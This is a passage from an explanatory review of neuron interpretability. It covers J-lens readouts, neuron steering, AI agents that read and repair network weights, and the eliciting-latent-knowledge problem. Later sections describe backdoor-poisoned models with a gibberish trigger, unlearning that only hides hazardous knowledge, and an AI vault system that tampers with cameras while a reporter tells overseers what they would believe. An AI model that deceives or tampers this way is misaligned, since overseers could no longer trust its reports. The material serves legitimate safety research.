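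A 2.9% increase in loss may correspond to a substantial loss of capacity. If the original loss were 2, it would rise by 0.058, and the probability of the correct next token would fall by about 6% on average. Korznikov and colleagues found that loss in their TinyStories models varies with MLP width to the power of −0.038, so halving the width raises the loss by about 2.7%. Those models are tiny, and the comparison is rough.

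An average can also hide damage to particular abilities. One part of the companion study is about "restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", meaning activations where a neuron's gate input and up value are both negative. These activations are weak, but Gerstner and Schütze found their neuron's link to "again" in activations of this kind. If the model needs some of them to reason, a description can't safely leave out activations just because they are weak.

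### Sorting a neuron's uses into modes

After weak activations are removed, a neuron's strong activations could still have more than one meaning. To study this, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons it affected. They grouped activations with similar connections and call each group a mode.

The appendix, for example, describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Two texts about Colorado that look different belong to the same mode if they involve the same earlier and later neurons. A text about a tornado involves other neurons, so it belongs to the second mode. Most of the neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons with several important modes had only a small number of them.

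This is a better criterion than a researcher's sense of whether two meanings are related, because it uses the network's own connections. It partly addresses Nanda's complaint about loose definitions, but someone still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode. A lenient threshold will produce fewer modes. The method could also put two unrelated subjects into one mode if the network handles them in the same way. Tigges and colleagues intend this, since they are interested in a neuron's function first and the similarity of its texts second, but it means that a neuron with one mode doesn't necessarily have one meaning. The study includes random-direction baselines, a control that the BERT experiment showed to be necessary, although its abstract gives no figures for them.

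Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They conclude that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions, which a short description can cover. This conclusion is more cautious than the title of Cammarata's essay and easier to test.

### Testing the descriptions

AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested them in three main ways.

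In the detection test, a judge model read each neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron fires in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages where the neuron doesn't fire were random text, which is easy to reject, as in the tests of SAE features. Suppose the Colorado neuron had the description "U.S. states", and 2% of random passages mention a state. On a test with equal numbers of Colorado passages and random ones, a judge that looked for states would accept every Colorado passage and wrongly accept 2% of the random ones, so it would be 99% accurate. The test would need passages about Utah or Wyoming to expose the error. A score of 95% against random text therefore shows that the descriptions are roughly right, but not that they are precise.

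Simulation is more demanding. Much as in OpenAI's ablation scoring, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description, and measured how much of the damage from removing the neuron this repaired:

share repaired = (damage from ablation − damage with simulated activations) / (largest repair possible in the test)

A description that didn't help would score 0. The average score was 73%, but this covers only strong activations and counts only the damage that could be repaired. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be repaired, a score of 73% would mean repairing about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage. This is still the study's best evidence that the descriptions capture something the network uses, because vague descriptions would not predict how strongly a neuron fires from one token to the next.

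The third test, input synthesis, measures whether new text written from a description activates the neuron. The resulting passages made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a body of text with 10 billion tokens. A wrong description would be unlikely to produce such passages, and the test does not depend on which excerpts a researcher happens to collect.

But success shows only that the description names at least some of what activates the neuron. Text packed with references to Colorado could produce a record activation without revealing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes. Finding a missing meaning requires starting from the neuron's activations and looking for those the description fails to predict. Detection against random text seldom does this for a rare meaning, because few of the random passages will contain it.

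### Labels for neurons and an account of the network

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every description were correct. He told Hindustan Times that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together form part of a plan to take over the world, and no one could tell this from either description. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups.

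Tracing modes partly answers this objection, because it records which neurons act together on a given occasion. But it only covers combinations that occur in the texts a researcher examines, and a dangerous combination might be designed to occur rarely. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

The same gap explains how Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center could respond, as *Media Monitor* reports, that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models without directly contradicting the 90% figure. Cammarata counted neurons whose main job he can name, but to explain the inner workings, researchers would also have to show how those jobs combine to produce the model's behavior.

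Cammarata hopes that the second task becomes easier as the first progresses. In passages that thezvi quotes, he compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each answer constrains the ones that cross it. He therefore thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to extract one vague concept such as deception, which probably has a finer structure that researchers won't see until they look. Larger models would help, because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognize.

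The crossword comparison holds only if wrong descriptions reliably conflict with their neighbors. A wrong letter in a crossword soon makes another word impossible, but the description "U.S. states" for a Colorado neuron might fit well enough with everything around it. Arora and colleagues also needed a very large number of connections to account for even a simple choice of verb. Cammarata calls the final step of his argument, that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

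## Reading neurons by what they add to the output

Most of the neuron research described so far starts from the texts that make neurons fire. A neuron affects the rest of the model only through its output vector, which is the same whatever made it fire. Jasmine Shone, of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Lisa Dunlap, of Anthropic, start from this vector in two studies published on November 23, 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) revisits three observations that turned researchers away from neurons: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, a model's representation of a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

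An output vector is a list of thousands of numbers, so a person can't read it directly. Shone and Dunlap put it into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

### The Jacobian lens

The simplest way to read a vector in words is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as the output-centric descriptions of SAE features do. This method ignores the later layers, which may turn the vector into something else. In the Dallas example, a vector for "Dallas" matters mainly because later layers use it to get to Texas and then Austin.

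The J-lens estimates what the later layers do on average. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, which gives the effect of a small change in each entry of one vector on each entry of another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) sets out the calculation for a layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average over texts and positions p of Σ ∂h_L(p′) / ∂h_ℓ(p), summed over all p′ ≥ p

Here h_ℓ(p) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position p, and h_L(p′) is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The sum includes later positions because a concept may affect words that the model writes much later. The result is a single matrix for each layer. The readout for a direction d is then a score for every token in the vocabulary:

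score of a token = u · (J_ℓ d)

The vector u is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the model's final normalization. If adding a little of d raises the score of "John" by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 per unit in three contexts, the lens gives the average effect, 0.3.

The same calculation can run backward, by multiplying u by the transpose of J_ℓ. This gives a fixed vector at layer ℓ, called the token's J-lens vector, whose dot product with d is the token's score. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks all tokens by these scores and reports the highest and lowest. It also looks for a few J-lens vectors whose weighted sum, with no negative weights, comes close to d.

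Experiments on Claude suggest that the model uses the representations the J-lens finds. While Claude was working out how many legs a spider has, researchers replaced the J-lens representation of "spider" with that of "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6, according to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. A set of outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

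### What the lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues built the lens to find verbalizable information, which *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) defines as what a model does not output but could if asked. They use "J-space" for the vectors that can be expressed with a small number of J-lens vectors. A large part of a model's processing lies outside this space. The Decoder reports that with the J-space suppressed, Claude still spoke fluently and answered simple factual questions, but could no longer summarize, rhyme or make multi-step inferences. In one test, it continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish but called the language French and attributed the text to Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez.

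In a forum comment, Pranav Viswanath quotes the Anthropic researchers as saying that the lens accounts for less than a tenth of the activity in Claude's internal processing. Viswanath split concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and inserted each into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model denied that anyone had inserted the outside part, but Viswanath reports that this part still had effects. This result is informal, but it fits the suppression experiment.

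Averaging can also hide a direction's effect. Suppose a direction raises the score of "boat" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average is zero, so the lens shows no connection with boats, even though the direction changes the score in every context. The gradients also describe only the effects of small changes, so when a neuron fires strongly, the later layers may respond differently than the gradients predict.

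Some of the gradients are also noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address this with the J++ lens, which they presented in October as preliminary work. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. For example, if a direction raises the score of "John" by 0.4 at 80% of positions, and noisy gradients give −1.0 at the other 20%, the J-lens averages these to 0.12. Discarding the noisy cluster restores the score to 0.4.

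The J++ lens also filters out spurious tokens and changes the backward pass, as an earlier variant called the R-lens did to make the J-lens more faithful in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. Because it still produces one matrix per layer, it can easily replace the J-lens but doesn't solve the "boat" problem. The clusters might separate the two kinds of context, but the combined matrix can give only one result for both.

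### A neuron that adds "John"

Shone and Dunlap's opening example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It helps the model produce "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron fires, from Transluce's database, does not mention John.

Someone who studied only the neuron's inputs would see it respond to password software and the New Testament, and would probably call it polysemantic. Its output is much simpler, because it makes the same word more likely in both cases. This kind of reuse may explain the offshoots Cammarata describes.

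This neuron's gate input is positive only when its activation is negative. Its positive activations are therefore the weak, double-negative kind, and its strong activations are negative, so they add the output vector with its sign reversed. Suppose the lens gives "John" a score of −0.4 for the output vector. An activation of −5 then adds −5 × −0.4, or +2, to the score of "John". A researcher who read only the highest-scoring tokens for the output vector would miss "John", because its score is among the lowest.

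A neuron with a simple output may still represent more than one thing. John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, for example, are different subjects with the same name. Layer 28 is close to the end of the model's 32 layers, where the choice of the next word matters most, so a neuron for the word "John" is useful there whichever John the text is about. In an earlier layer, keeping the two apart could matter a great deal.

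### Two concepts at once

Under superposition, one would expect many neurons to add unrelated concepts to the output. For example, a neuron's output vector might raise both "John" and "copper" because the network used the neuron for both. Whenever the neuron helped the network name the Gospel's author, it would also make "copper" more likely, and other neurons would have to cancel this out. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret what neurons add, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

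This is compatible with the earlier evidence that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, since the "John" neuron does so too. It suggests that much of the apparent mixing is on the input side, where several kinds of text lead to one effect. But a low rate of mixed contributions does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning, because a gated neuron may add a different concept at each pole and still add only one of them on any given token.

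Like Cammarata's percentages, the result depends on what counts as one concept. With the J-lens, the vectors for different tokens also overlap. In *No Space Like J-Space*, thezvi reports that Claude's J-space typically holds about 25 concepts at a time, but the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene reduces this to perhaps six distinct ones because of the overlap. Someone must likewise decide whether two high-scoring tokens for a neuron belong to one concept or two.

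The two ways of using J-lens vectors also differ in whether their results depend on the network's internal coordinates, which *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* shows are partly arbitrary. One could double the first entry of every activation vector at a layer and halve every later weight that multiplies it, and the network would compute the same thing. Suppose two J-lens vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, and a neuron's output vector is (3, 1). The change turns the J-lens vectors into (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which are no longer at right angles, and the output vector into (6, 1). The neuron's score for the first token is 4 both before and after, so a ranking of tokens by score does not depend on the coordinates. The coordinates do affect the result of breaking the output vector into a sum of J-lens vectors, or of using the angle between two tokens'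 vectors to judge whether the tokens are related.

The most serious limitation is that the lens shows only what tokens can express. An output vector might contain "John" and also a component that changes where later layers attend. If that component has no consistent effect on any token, the lens will show only "John". Two subjects that share a name would also look like one concept. Switching the neuron off is a better check because it removes the whole vector, including anything the lens misses, but it shows the effect only on the texts in the experiment.

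The first finding therefore depends considerably on the lens. It is good evidence that neurons rarely push a model toward two unrelated words at once, which is surprising if networks mix concepts freely, but it is weaker evidence that each neuron does only one thing.

### The same output in another layer

The second objection to neurons is that different layers may encode the same concept differently. If "John" is one direction in layer 12 and a very different one in layer 20, a researcher would have to learn each layer's code before comparing neurons across layers. Earlier studies had found signs of such changes, and the J-lens has a separate matrix for each layer.

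Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If a vector that a neuron normally adds in layer 12 has much the same effect when added in layer 20, the two layers treat the vector alike. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and concluded that neurons write in "an approximately fixed basis".

The structure of a transformer makes this plausible. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a vector from layer 12 is still there in layer 20 unless something has cancelled it. If later layers used a completely different code, they would have to convert everything that earlier layers had added. The finding also relies less on the J-lens than the first, because moving an output intervenes directly in the network. But two layers with similar codes can still use a vector differently, so the J-lens may need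 a separate matrix for each layer even if the basis hardly changes.

If the result holds, neurons in different layers that add the same concept should have similar output vectors. Researchers could then group these neurons by output vector without first training a translation between the layers.

### Facts with many contributors

The third objection comes from experiments on factual recall. Huang and colleagues found no task for which a single neuron was enough to change GPT-2 XL's answer. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But they found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and that the model recalls the fact through several paths.

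A fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. Suppose the right answer leads its closest rival by 6 points, and 20 neurons each contribute half a point to that lead. Together the neurons add 10 points, and other parts of the model take away 4. Switching off any one of the 20 leaves a lead of 5.5, and the answer changes only when more than 12 are off. Each of the 20 could still have an obvious connection to the fact. It would be much worse for interpretability if the fact existed only in the overall pattern and no neuron's contribution meant anything by itself.

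The finding is weaker support for the first possibility if people or models see connections easily. Many neurons could seem related to the author of a Gospel, including any for religion, books, names or the ancient world. A useful comparison would be the share of randomly chosen active neurons that seem related to the same fact. The lens may also give an incomplete account of factual recall. Claude could still give simple factual answers when researchers suppressed its J-space, so a model may retrieve a fact partly by means that J-lens vectors do not capture.

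### Neurons as detectors of harmful text

Neuron outputs may be easier to read than researchers had assumed, but that alone doesn't make them useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in open-weight models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readouts, so the method needed no labeled examples or further training.

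The first task was to detect harmful text from neurons' activations. The neurons generally did better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They may beat keyword search because a neuron can respond to a subject that the text never names, as when instructions for a crime don't name the crime.

SAE features likewise did worse than trained probes, so a developer with good labels still has little reason to use anything but a classifier. Neurons are more attractive when nobody has yet collected examples of a kind of harm, because a description of the harm may be enough to find suitable neurons.

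Detection depends on what makes a neuron fire, so a monitor needs an accurate description of the neuron's inputs even when its effect on the output is easy to describe. Someone who used the "John" neuron to look for password cracking would also flag passages about the Gospels.

### Neurons as steering vectors

Steering relies on the output vector, so it is a more direct test of the first study's claims. To steer a model, an experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream:

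x′ = x + c · w

Here w is the steering vector and c sets its strength. Researchers often make a steering vector by averaging the activations on texts that show some behavior and subtracting the average on texts that do not. Shone and Dunlap used neurons' own output vectors instead. They describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in an amount that depends on the context. Steering adds the same vector whether or not the context would have activated the neuron. For a neuron like the one for "John", c has to be negative.

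Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steered behavior about as well as trained methods. This supports the first study's reading of output vectors, because a vector that meant something quite different from its label should not produce the intended behavior. The result is unlikely to be luck, even though Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons to choose from. With that many random directions in its 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the one closest to a given steering vector would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with it, so most of what it added would be unrelated to the intended change.

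Successful steering does not show that the model normally relies on the neuron for that behavior. The experimenter may add the vector more strongly than the neuron ever does, and in contexts where the neuron would be inactive. Finding out what the neuron normally contributes still requires switching it off and seeing what changes.

Shone and Dunlap also report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviors in finetuned models. They used neurons to study "unlearning" methods and found that most of those they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

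## AI agents that experiment on networks and read their weights

A model that writes a description from a fixed list of examples cannot test that description. If every example fits both "cats and cars" and "V shapes", distinguishing between the two descriptions requires a new input that fits only one of them. An agent, a language model that can run tools and act on the results, can make that input itself. This approach goes back at least to MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues built for image models in 2024. Goodfire's agents experimented on neurons in this way in 2026.

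### Choosing the next input

*AnyBottle* (2026) reproduces a MAIA prompt, shortened for a smaller model. The agent starts with the real images that activate a unit most strongly. It then writes Python code that can generate an image from a text prompt, edit an existing image, and measure the unit's activation on the result. Its instructions are to run small experiments of one to three images and revise its hypotheses after each result. The agent stops when it is confident, or after 25 rounds, and writes a description and a short label.

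Suppose such an agent investigated Cammarata's V-shape neuron. It might begin with the description "cats and cars", generate images of a cat from behind and a car from the side, and find that neither activates the neuron. It could also edit a picture of a car to flatten the nose, and see the activation fall. If the corner of a pool table then activated the neuron, the agent would have good reason to remove both cats and cars from its description.

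Experiments can mislead too. An edit that flattens a car's nose may also change the lighting, and the agent may attribute the neuron's response to the wrong change. The agent also decides when it has seen enough evidence. MAIA originally ran on GPT-4 with vision and had to put all the code for an experiment into one function. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, SAIA, that can run several blocks of code per experiment and reuse results from earlier ones. This makes longer investigations easier, but there is no known correct description of a real neuron to check the agent's conclusions against.

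### Functions with a known rule

The benchmark *FIND* (2023) replaces the neuron with a function whose rule the researchers already know, so they can check an agent's description of it. The agent chooses inputs, such as Japan, Mexico and Peru, sees the function's outputs, and writes a description. The researchers can compare the description with others or use it to predict the function's behavior.

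The agents of 2023 could often work out a function's overall behavior, but they tended to miss local details, which can be hard to find. For example, suppose a function returns 2x + 1 for numbers between −100 and 100, except between 5 and 8, where it returns 0. Ten random inputs have a 14% chance of including one from the exception, and the description "2x + 1" is right for 98.5% of the range. An agent has to look for exceptions deliberately, and it may see no reason to if its description fits every input it has tried.

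*FIND* concludes that methods based only on the language models of the time were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretability reliably. That conclusion is three years old and may not hold for current models. The benchmark also covers only what a function does, not the mechanism behind it.

### Reading 17,253 weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra a network's weights but no way to run the network. They reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), that the model could read, repair and write small networks "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms".

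A successful repair shows that a change to the weights had the intended effect, but not why. A correct description shows that the reader has identified something the network does. A complete account would explain how the network's parts produce its output on every input, including unusual ones.

For the first reading test, Takehi and colleagues trained four networks on simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. Astra named all four games from the printed weights, without tools or a list of candidates.

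The design of the networks made this easier than it sounds. Each network receives a 10 × 10 grid with five channels, which the prompt labels by role, such as "agent" and "moving objects". That gives 500 inputs, each with a weight to each of 32 hidden units. So 16,000 of the 17,253 weights connect directly to a known square of the board and a known kind of object. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned them into a picture with a few lines of code:

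strength of an input = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

In the Breakout network, the strong inputs of the "agent" channel form a row along the bottom of the board, where the paddle moves. Training changes a first-layer weight only when its input is active, so squares that the paddle never visits keep their small initial weights.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent check of the post, carried out at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly 12 times out of 12, but both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so the models were reading the weights and not guessing from the prompt.

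Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three additional games. In Whac-A-Mole, the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but concluded that the agent collected a mole by stepping on it. In another game, an asteroid falls toward a spaceship that fires at it. Astra described the layout almost exactly, but never detected that the ship was firing and called the game Frogger. Its best result was on a shooting game in which the agent never leaves the middle row. In one of three runs, Astra reasoned that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the agent, and correctly inferred that they fire shots.

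There is some evidence that AI agents can read weights beyond the input layer. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorts the MIT experiments by strength and singles out one on small language models without their input and output layers. Astra used a method published by human researchers to identify the attention heads (separate units of attention) that copy earlier text in all three models, with no false positives. However, it failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two models was sycophantic.

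Other tests also suggest that models' ability to read weights is narrow. Liu and Yang, cited in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), found that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably without tools but did worse on networks of 3,457. The labeled grid may explain why Astra succeeded with the larger game networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested another model and attributes its answers to "local arithmetic plus priors" rather than to tracing how information flows through the network.

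### Repairing a model that loops

The best-known repair was of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model that often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at math without training it. For this task, Astra had Python and up to 50 forward passes, or runs of the model, on practice problems. According to Goedecke, Astra wrote four pairs of looping and non-looping texts and measured which weights contributed to the difference.

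Astra traced the loops to one direction, u, that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 add to the residual stream. It then subtracted some of u from 64 columns of each MLP's output matrix:

new column = old column − c · u

Each column is the output vector of one neuron, so Astra changed what 128 neurons add when they fire. Each vector has 1,024 entries, so the edit covered 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

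The model's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Maier reports that the share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%. This means about 7% of answers finished before the edit, and about as many were correct. After the edit, 67% finished and 48% were correct. The edit let the model finish more of its answers, but there is no sign that it improved the mathematics in them. An engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model from the published logs and repeated the evaluation. The result may still depend on luck, because Astra was run only once for each number of forward passes, and the run with 25 passes reached only 14.1%.

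It is less clear whether Astra found the cause of the loops. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) tested the public version of the edited model with limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the edit rarely ended the loops. The edit did weaken the direction Astra had targeted, since the layer 15 residual stream's cosine similarity with u on looping text fell from about 0.21 to 0.07. But in the same paper, nine minutes of gradient descent produced a different edit that stopped loops and barely changed this similarity. The direction can therefore be present without a loop. It may contribute to looping, but the successful repair doesn't show that it is the cause.

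The other MIT repair was to a controller for a virtual car that had to back up before jumping a ramp. The original controller failed in all 256 attempts. Astra changed 3.5% of its 171,664 weights in a single reply, without tools, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Luck can't explain that result, but it comes from one edit to one controller. A repair can also bypass the old mechanism. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* reports that when Lehmann asked models to repair game-playing networks, Astra rebuilt the strategy while Opus 5.5 made small edits.

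A better test of diagnosis is to damage a network on purpose and see whether the agent undoes the damage. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) separately measures whether the score improves, whether the agent finds the fault, and how many weights return to their exact original values. When told in its prompt that the fault was swapped columns, Astra raised one model's score from 57.8% to 76.6% and restored 99.7% of the damaged weights. On a second model with the same kind of fault, it restored none of the damaged weights. *WeightBench* (2026) likewise finds that language models can write small controllers but lack the precision to make repairs without causing other damage.

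### Networks written as programs

Astra also wrote networks from scratch. Its Breakout network scored 517, compared with 25 for a PPO network of the same design. Goworek and colleagues got 514, 550 and 307 in three runs. Astra did just as well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, which rules out the possibility that it was reproducing a memorized network. The PPO baseline was probably weak, since a tuned version elsewhere scored 679, though perhaps under different conditions. In Seaquest, another of the three games, PPO scored 88.9 and Astra's network scored 53.1.

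These networks are translations of simple programs. In the Breakout network, two units track the ball's direction and four predict the column where it will land. The next layer moves the paddle toward that column. Its weights are as large as 1,000, so even a small difference switches a unit fully on or off. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero.

Goworek and colleagues gave the weights and the game's rules to Opus 5.5 and Astra separately, and asked each to translate the network into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also showed that the network ignores the bricks. Each program comes close to a complete account of the network, and passed a stricter test than *FIND*'s agents faced, because a single wrong move would have counted against it. But Astra had built this network from a few readable rules,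 whereas a PPO network uses nearly all of its weights. Astra's readings of the three new games show how much it misses in a PPO network.

The approach also does badly where no short program exists. On handwritten digits, Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 97% for ordinary training. Even for games, code works better than these networks. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) tested language models on 20 unpublished families of games. The best model's networks solved 56% of the test episodes, while the strongest models' Python programs solved 97–100%.

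The Turing Institute team concluded that language models can read and write small networks, but for now this is limited to compiling hand-designed programs and reading the layout of the input layer. They call it "a promising but early tool for interpretability".

### Trusting the explainer

Astra is thousands of times larger than the language models it repaired, and nobody can fully explain how it works. OpenAI also hides Astra's full reasoning. Even when Astra's answer is correct, its explanation may be wrong.

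Goworek and colleagues saw Astra identify a poisoned model correctly but explain its choice wrongly. They gave it the weights of two small language models, one of which they had poisoned so that a keyword would make it write gibberish. Astra could read the files but not run code. When the poison was present throughout training, Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs. Its evidence was that some rare tokens had trained input vectors only in the poisoned model, and it mistook these tokens for the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. Someone who saw only the ten correct picks might well have believed Astra's explanation. When the researchers added the poison after ordinary training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. It mostly claimed that the poisoned model had learned to stop early, which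 was also wrong. Astra did not find the keyword in any run.

An agent's stated confidence is also unreliable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

The Python versions of the Breakout network are easier to trust because anyone can check them by running the program and the network on the same game states and counting the disagreements. A claim about what causes a loop takes more work to check, but an experimenter can still remove the supposed cause and see whether the loop still occurs. The hardest claim to check is that a network contains no hidden trigger, because a search that finds nothing produces nothing an experimenter can test.

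Adding a second AI system to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. The Turing Institute's study illustrates how hard it is to keep the checker independent. Opus 5.5 and Astra wrote most of the study's code, which nobody has independently reviewed, and another AI agent checked whether the two models had obeyed the rule against running the network. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that Astra's ability probably emerged because its training included earlier experiments by people. If so, several AI explainers may look for the same published mechanisms and agree, yet miss new ones.

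## Proposals to elicit what a network takes to be true

Even a correct account of every neuron might not show whether a network represents Sydney or Canberra as Australia's capital. Several proposals instead aim to assign a truth value or a probability to a whole sentence, regardless of which units the network uses to compute it. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, after a 2021 report about an AI system that guards a diamond.

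### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that controls a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

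Many of these sequences are too complicated to follow, so people have to judge them by the footage. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can then get as good a rating as one that stops the thief. But the predictor must take the tampering into account to predict the footage correctly. In this sense it "knows" something that the footage does not show, and the problem is to train it to report this. Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to plain questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

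The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. The developers train it on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in scenarios where they can't be sure.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and its human overseers reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. The two nets can have different variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

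One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the coordinates at which the predictor places the diamond and converts them into one of the person's options. Another, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. They disagree only when the footage would fool a person:

| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
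|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it after hacking the camera | Safe | Gone | Safe |

The developers try to train only on cases like the first two, where the reporters have identical losses no matter how many cases are added. Including cases of the third kind favors the simulator, because their labels are wrong. Suppose people mislabel 20 of 10,000 scenarios. A perfect translator then disagrees with 20 training labels, while a perfect simulator matches them all.

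Christiano and colleagues do not claim that training would produce the simulator. They reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that keeps working however capable AI systems become. A strategy that does not meet this standard might still work on most real networks.

### Labels from someone who knows more

The human simulator would do worse if the labels came from someone who knew more than a viewer. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then label what really happened. The operator might exploit one of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, and a viewer might not think to check for that one. But a reporter could simulate a very thorough person who checks for all hundred. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relies on physics unknown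 to people.

One proposal is to have AI assistants teach people the physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science that people can follow. A system that could explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape. The developers might therefore lack the resources to train an assistant that can explain everything the vault's predictor uses. People might instead adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage, but if that model has no variable for "diamond", they could no longer label the diamond as safe or gone.

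The remaining problem is to find which parts of an unfamiliar model correspond to familiar things. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology identification. They also consider penalties that might favor the translator when both reporters behave identically in training, but they find counterexamples to those too.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of worlds for which the predictor expects the same camera footage. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A reporter that answers as a human watching the footage would has to give the same answers for both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. This needs no human labels, but a reporter could earn the reward by imitating people and varying some of its answers according to an irrelevant detail of the predictor's state.

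In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl (2026) proves more generally that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem is narrower than the title suggests, since it doesn't rule out strategies that usually work or strategies that look inside the network.

### Contrast-consistent search

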